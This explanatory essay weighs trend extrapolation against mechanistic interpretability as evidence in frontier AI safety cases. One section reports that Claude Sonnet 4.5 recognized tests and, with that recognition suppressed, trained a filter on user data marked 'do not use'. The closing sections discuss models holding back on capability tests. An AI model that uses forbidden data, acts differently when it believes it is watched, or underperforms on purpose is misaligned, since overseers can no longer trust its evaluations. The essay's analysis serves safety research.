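The shortest proof gives the weakest guarantee because the explanation is slightly wrong. It ignores some small effects, and a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation omits does as much harm as possible. When Gross and colleagues left out a step that used their knowledge of which quantities barely vary, the minimum accuracy guaranteed by the shortest proof fell from 70 to 35 percent. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

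*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade mechanistic explanations. An accurate explanation gives a strong guarantee, and a simple one gives a short proof. This test is stricter than checking whether an explanation reproduces a network's outputs on a sample of inputs, because the guarantee covers every input specified in the theorem.

This test is also much harder to pass in a large model. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the number of possible 100-token prompts has 471 digits, so it is impossible to check them all and predictions have to rely on the explanation. Small errors in the explanation can also multiply. In a hypothetical model, each of ten layers could at most double an error it receives. Many errors would cancel in practice, but a proof that didn't account for this would have to allow for a 1,024-fold increase.

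Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer network. They approximated several tables of weights that the network multiplies together, and the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that deeper networks often have no short explanation of why errors don't build up, though they did not test this. As one alternative, they suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst cases, which would give up the certainty of a proof. A proof also needs a precise definition of success, which is easy to write for finding the largest number but much harder to write for honesty.

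### Where mechanistic analysis falls short

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers have looked for more specific units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoder features help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used to train the detector. The features did worse than linear probes, which need little compute and draw one boundary through the activations. The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

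Other tests of sparse autoencoders as probes were also disappointing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding them to ordinary methods did not consistently improve results, though it leaves open whether they help with other tasks. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough simple method for comparison.

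Part of the problem may be that sparse autoencoders often find the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested them on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features while accounting for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them.

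These results are evidence against one way of dividing a model into parts, but much weaker evidence against forecasting from internals in general, since linear probes read the same activations and detected harmful intent better. The probes explained less, though, because a probe can detect harmful intent without showing how the model represents it or what the model will do about it.

Mechanistic accounts are also usually incomplete. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, researchers may find one pathway behind a behavior and miss others that also produce it. The review recommends that they report how much of the model they searched. A search can support the claim "we found no deception circuit among the highest-scoring tenth of the connections", but not the much broader claim "the model has no deception circuit". The broader claim has even less support if they searched a sparse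 autoencoder's features, because those features may leave out a mechanism that is present in the model.

Careful explanations of even small networks have needed revision. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks learn group operations, a class of mathematical tasks that includes modular addition. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another. A third team showed in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one. Each explanation fitted much of the evidence, but that did not rule out the alternatives.

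Larger models add practical difficulties. According to the same review, training one tool that traces computation across layers can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion parameters. Most methods for finding circuits explain why a model chose a single token, but a plan or a deception may unfold over thousands of tokens. Even if developers find the parts behind a behavior, they may not be able to control it, because other parts may compensate for any changes they make.

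### Comparing curves and mechanisms fairly

The Delphi scaling law's prediction was off by 0.2 percent, and no forecast from a model's internals is nearly as accurate. But the law predicted an average over many texts, where errors on individual tokens largely cancel, whereas Li and colleagues predicted how particular networks would treat inputs chosen to make them disagree. A scaling law is also useful before a model exists, while a mechanistic account normally requires a model that is finished or at least in training.

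Mechanistic findings do not automatically carry over to the next model. Biderman and colleagues note that most studies of circuits examine a single model. Researchers who find a circuit in the smallest version of GPT-2 typically don't know whether the next larger version has it, or whether it would appear again if the model were trained with a different random seed. A developer who relied on such a circuit would have to look for it again in every new model.

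Li and colleagues' bracket experiment allows a more direct comparison, because they also used only the training settings (depth, width and weight decay) to forecast which networks would follow the nesting rule. Like the inputs to a scaling law, these settings contain no information about what a particular network has learned. The table compares the forecasts by AUROC.

| Basis of the forecast | Random split of the networks | Unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay |
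|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Training settings gave the best forecasts when the forecaster had results from similar networks, but they were almost useless for an unfamiliar combination of settings, where forecasts from internals were more useful. Simple statistics, such as the largest attention weight, predicted behavior at least as well as the attention heads that Li and colleagues could interpret. Much of the benefit therefore came from measuring the internals rather than understanding them.

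Training settings could not predict which of the 79 question-forming networks had learned the right rule, because the networks had the same design and differed essentially only in their random seeds. The heads that focused on the main verb still distinguished the networks that had learned it from those that had not, with an AUROC of 0.76.

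## What each can support in a safety argument

An AUROC of 0.76 is good enough for choosing which networks to study further, but not for justifying the release of a model that could be dangerous. To show that a model is safe, a developer has to say how strong the evidence needs to be and then show that it meets that standard.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the assumption that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Besides listing the tests a model passed, the developer therefore has to explain why a model that passes them is unlikely to cause serious harm.

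The simplest kind is an inability argument, which claims that the model could not do the harm even without any safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. Some of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. They build the argument from the top down:

1. The main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
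2. They divide this claim into scenarios, each with an attacker, a kind of help and a target. In one, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They choose the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't enable those probably can't enable harder ones.
3. They replace the claim about real attacks with a claim about proxy tasks, such as exercises in which a participant breaks into a practice system.
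4. The evidence is the model's results on those tasks, in some setups working alone and in others helping a person.

Every step adds an assumption, such as that the list of scenarios is complete or that the exercises resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues write the main objections, which they call defeaters, into the case. Nobody can test for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the developer promises to watch for new ones after release and to revise the case.

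Company policies increasingly rely on such arguments. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from a dangerous threshold. The 2026 version instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, because Anthropic can't yet specify in advance which tests will show whether a model is safe. Anthropic expects arguments about sabotage by AI systems to rely heavily at first on the models' limited abilities. Later arguments will probably also need evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

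Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Goemans and colleagues defend a qualitative limit on overall risk, since nobody can yet calculate that risk reliably. A qualitative limit is reasonable for the main claim of a safety argument, but a developer who relies on a forecast for a supporting claim needs a number to compare the forecast's error with.

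### An argument from a trend

Suppose a developer wants to show, before training its next model, that the model will succeed at no more than 20 percent of a set of cyberattack tasks. It fits a curve to its earlier models and extends it. The argument needs three premises:

- The next model belongs to the same series as the models behind the curve.
- The measure tracks the hazard, so a model with a low score really is less able to do harm.
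- The error in the dangerous direction is bounded. A forecast that is too high may cause a needless delay, but one that is too low may lead to the release of a dangerous model.

A trend can change without warning. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss figures began improving seven times as fast in February 2026. Extrapolating from the earlier trend would have predicted only about a seventh of the improvement that followed.

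A measure such as pretraining loss can also stop tracking capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

An invented example shows how the size of the error matters. The developer's curve forecasts 13 percent, 7 points below the limit. Suppose the median error of such forecasts is either 4 points or 21 points, about the medians for the hinted and ordinary scaling laws on math problems. The table assumes that the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero.

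| Typical error | Chance that the true score is above 20% | Buffer that cuts this chance to 5% | Highest forecast that passes with the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 12% | 10 points | 10% |
| 21 points | 41% | 51 points | None |

With a typical error of 21 points, the claim fails whatever the forecast, because the buffer is larger than the limit itself. The bell curve is a rough guide here, since scores can't fall below zero. With a typical error of 4 points, the claim holds if the developer can accept a 12 percent chance of being wrong, but not if it will accept at most 5 percent.

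These figures assume that the method errs equally often in both directions. If its forecasts were 5 points too low on average, with the same spread, the 12 percent would become 37 percent. A good track record provides limited assurance. If none of a method's 20 comparable forecasts had been more than 7 points too low, the chance of such an error next time could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 forecasts without such an error, which is more than the number of frontier models any developer has trained.

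### Buffers and repeated tests

The buffer in the table covers only the forecast's error. A released model can also become more capable as people find better ways to use it. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case includes a buffer for one year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and another for additional training. Once the improvements use up the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case. If the developer in the example expected such improvements to add 4 points, the highest acceptable forecast would drop from 10 percent to 6 percent.

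Once the model exists, the developer can test it instead of relying on the forecast. Suppose it solves 26 of 200 tasks, which is again 13 percent. Allowing only for chance variation, the upper limit would be about 18 percent at 95 percent confidence, so the test would support the claim without any curve. The tasks still have to be representative, and the testers have to get the model to do its best.

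A forecast is most useful for deciding how often to test. Under the power law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to accuracy, with the exponent of 0.3 used earlier, a model that scores 13 percent would score 19 percent with twice the compute and 26 percent with four times as much. A developer who tested only after each fourfold increase could miss the model crossing the limit. One who tested after each doubling would just catch it, with almost no margin for measurement error. A wrong curve does less harm when used to schedule tests, because the next test will reveal the error.

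### Trends in company documents

Anthropic already uses trends to judge whether a model is unusual. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, compares the model with a straight line fitted to eight earlier points on a capabilities index. The line rises about 13.6 points a year, and the model was about 1.0 point above it, or roughly four weeks ahead of the trend.

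That is fair evidence that the model belongs to the same series, but weak evidence about any particular danger, since a model can be average overall and unusually good at cyberattacks. It also doesn't explain why the model was on the line. The commenter suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 on the outputs of the stronger Mythos Preview, in which case Opus 4.7 was on the line only because of a model that was ahead of it.

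Anthropic's 2026 policy also defines one of its thresholds by a trend. A model reaches the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The baseline is the fastest progress over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if normal progress multiplied the combined effect of compute and better methods by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81.

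METR's plausible range for the recent speedup at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, spans the threshold, though the comparison period may differ from Anthropic's baseline. More data might not narrow the range much, because a lot of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders also have trouble checking Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relies substantially on private evidence, including the company's own monitoring for signs of acceleration.

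### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats training compute as a sign of capability. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce any serious risks it poses to society.

The Act's preamble calls compute one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities. It also notes that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Tests of the finished model can't provide this advance notice. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models trained with less compute or change the threshold.

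For models below the threshold, the rule amounts to a short inability argument: they are unlikely to be capable enough to need these checks. This argument works only as long as compute predicts ability. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of six each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations when the Act came into force in August 2024 would take about 2.8 × 10²³ two years later.

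In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and wrote that recent gains in capability had come mostly from algorithmic progress. backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and worries about international agreements that would monitor only large computing clusters. A commenter replied that the very largest Claude models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

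The disclosure weakens the case for thresholds of 10²⁶ operations more than for the EU's lower one, which would still cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the views of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. When Anthropic supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, it called 10²⁶ a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also wants rules to take into account what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

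Compute remains a sensible way to decide which developers must write a safety case, because it is easy to measure, hard to misjudge by a factor of ten, and available early. Falling below a compute threshold is a much weaker reason to exempt a model from scrutiny, and it gets weaker every year the threshold stays fixed.

A limit on loss would avoid part of this problem, because better pretraining methods lower the loss at the same compute. Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several weaknesses. A company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, and its perplexity would be infinite. Companies could also keep discovering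 better training methods without using them, then catch up quickly once the limit was lifted. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit as part of a larger set of rules, with outside auditors to catch cheating.

### An argument from a mechanism

A developer could argue instead that a model is safe because of how it works. Suppose researchers find an internal process that makes a model refuse to help with attacks. To conclude that the released model will refuse too, they need three different premises:

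- The mechanism they found is what drives the behavior.
- It still drives the behavior in deployment, where the inputs differ from those they studied.
- No second mechanism can produce the same harm.

Anthropic tested something close to this before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model behaved better in safety tests than its predecessors, but it often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. The researchers wanted to know whether it would behave just as well if it didn't recognize the tests.

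The researchers looked for features whose activity on honeypot prompts, scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, had increased during training. One feature seemed to represent fake or suspicious content. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* mentions another that represented "rationalism and AI safety". The researchers then suppressed such features while the model worked through simulated situations. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they also used directions they found by contrasting statements that a scenario was fictional with statements that it was real.

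Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a simulation in which the model had to improve a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". Normally it left the data out. When researchers suppressed the suspicious-content feature, the model trained the filter on the data and acknowledged that this violated the policy. Single runs vary by chance, but across many simulations, suppressing such features generally made unethical behavior more common.

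By the interventionist standard, this is good evidence that recognizing tests was one cause of the good behavior, but it does not show how much of the ordinary variation in behavior the features explain. To measure this, the researchers collected ten responses to each of 100 honeypot prompts and checked whether the features' activity predicted which responses would be bad. They used an earlier version of the model because the final one mentioned being tested too often for a reliable comparison. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted bad behavior only slightly better than chance.

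The premise about what drives the behavior is therefore only partly true. Anthropic concludes that several mechanisms probably improved the model's behavior during training, some unrelated to recognizing tests. It also notes that the effect does not require a scheming model, since recognizing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

The most useful result for a safety case was that Sonnet 4.5 still behaved about as well as or better than Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 in every suppression experiment. An argument based on this result depends on suppression imitating real use well and on the older models having been safe enough, not on a complete account of why the model behaves well. Suppression could fail to imitate real use if the model also recognized tests by another internal route that the researchers left intact. Anthropic acknowledges that even a perfect understanding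 of behavior in contrived tests would not be enough, and calls for more realistic tests.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely separate tests from real use. The effects on behavior have been modest so far, but the company calls the trend worth watching. Outside researchers disagree about whether evaluation awareness rises with model size, so it would be difficult to forecast. Measuring it in each model, as Anthropic does, is safer.

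### Using both kinds of evidence

If a model cannot carry out an attack, it doesn't matter which internal parts might have been involved. A developer who argues from a trend therefore doesn't have to rule out a second mechanism, as one who relies on a mechanistic account does. Trends are also available before training, when stopping costs least, and anyone with the forecasts and results can check how accurate the forecasts were. The case for relying on a trend is strongest when the trend comes from a controlled series of models, the forecast is far below the limit, and direct tests follow soon afterward.

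Inability arguments stop working when models become capable enough to do the harm. The developer then has to argue about what the model will do, and good behavior in tests is weak evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Experiments that suppress this recognition can show how behavior would change without it, which no curve fitted to test scores can do. In principle, analysis of a model's internals could support a much stronger claim. A proof like those for one-layer networks covers every input within its scope, so it would hold even if the model contained a second mechanism, but nobody can produce one for a large model.

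A developer can use a model's internals to check a premise of the trend argument. For instance, if the features for recognizing tests are much more active in a new model than in older ones, the new model's scores may not belong on the same curve. Broad testing can also check a mechanistic argument, because a second harmful mechanism might show up as bad behavior that the first one can't explain.

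A safety argument can also combine two separate arguments, one that the model can't do the harm and one that it won't. Suppose the first has a 12 percent chance of being wrong, as in the example with a 4-point error, and the second has a 20 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 2.4 percent. If they tend to fail together, it could be as high as 12 percent, in which case the second argument adds nothing.

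Benchmark scores and studies of a model's internals could easily fail together if both rest on the same tests. A model that recognized the tests and held back would get a low score, and researchers studying its internals on the same prompts would see only its cautious behavior. Researchers can partly address this by training a copy of the model on the dangerous tasks and measuring how well it does then, which makes the ability estimate less dependent on whether the model holds back. Larsen and colleagues suggest a similar step for auditors who suspect that a company has disguised what its model can do.
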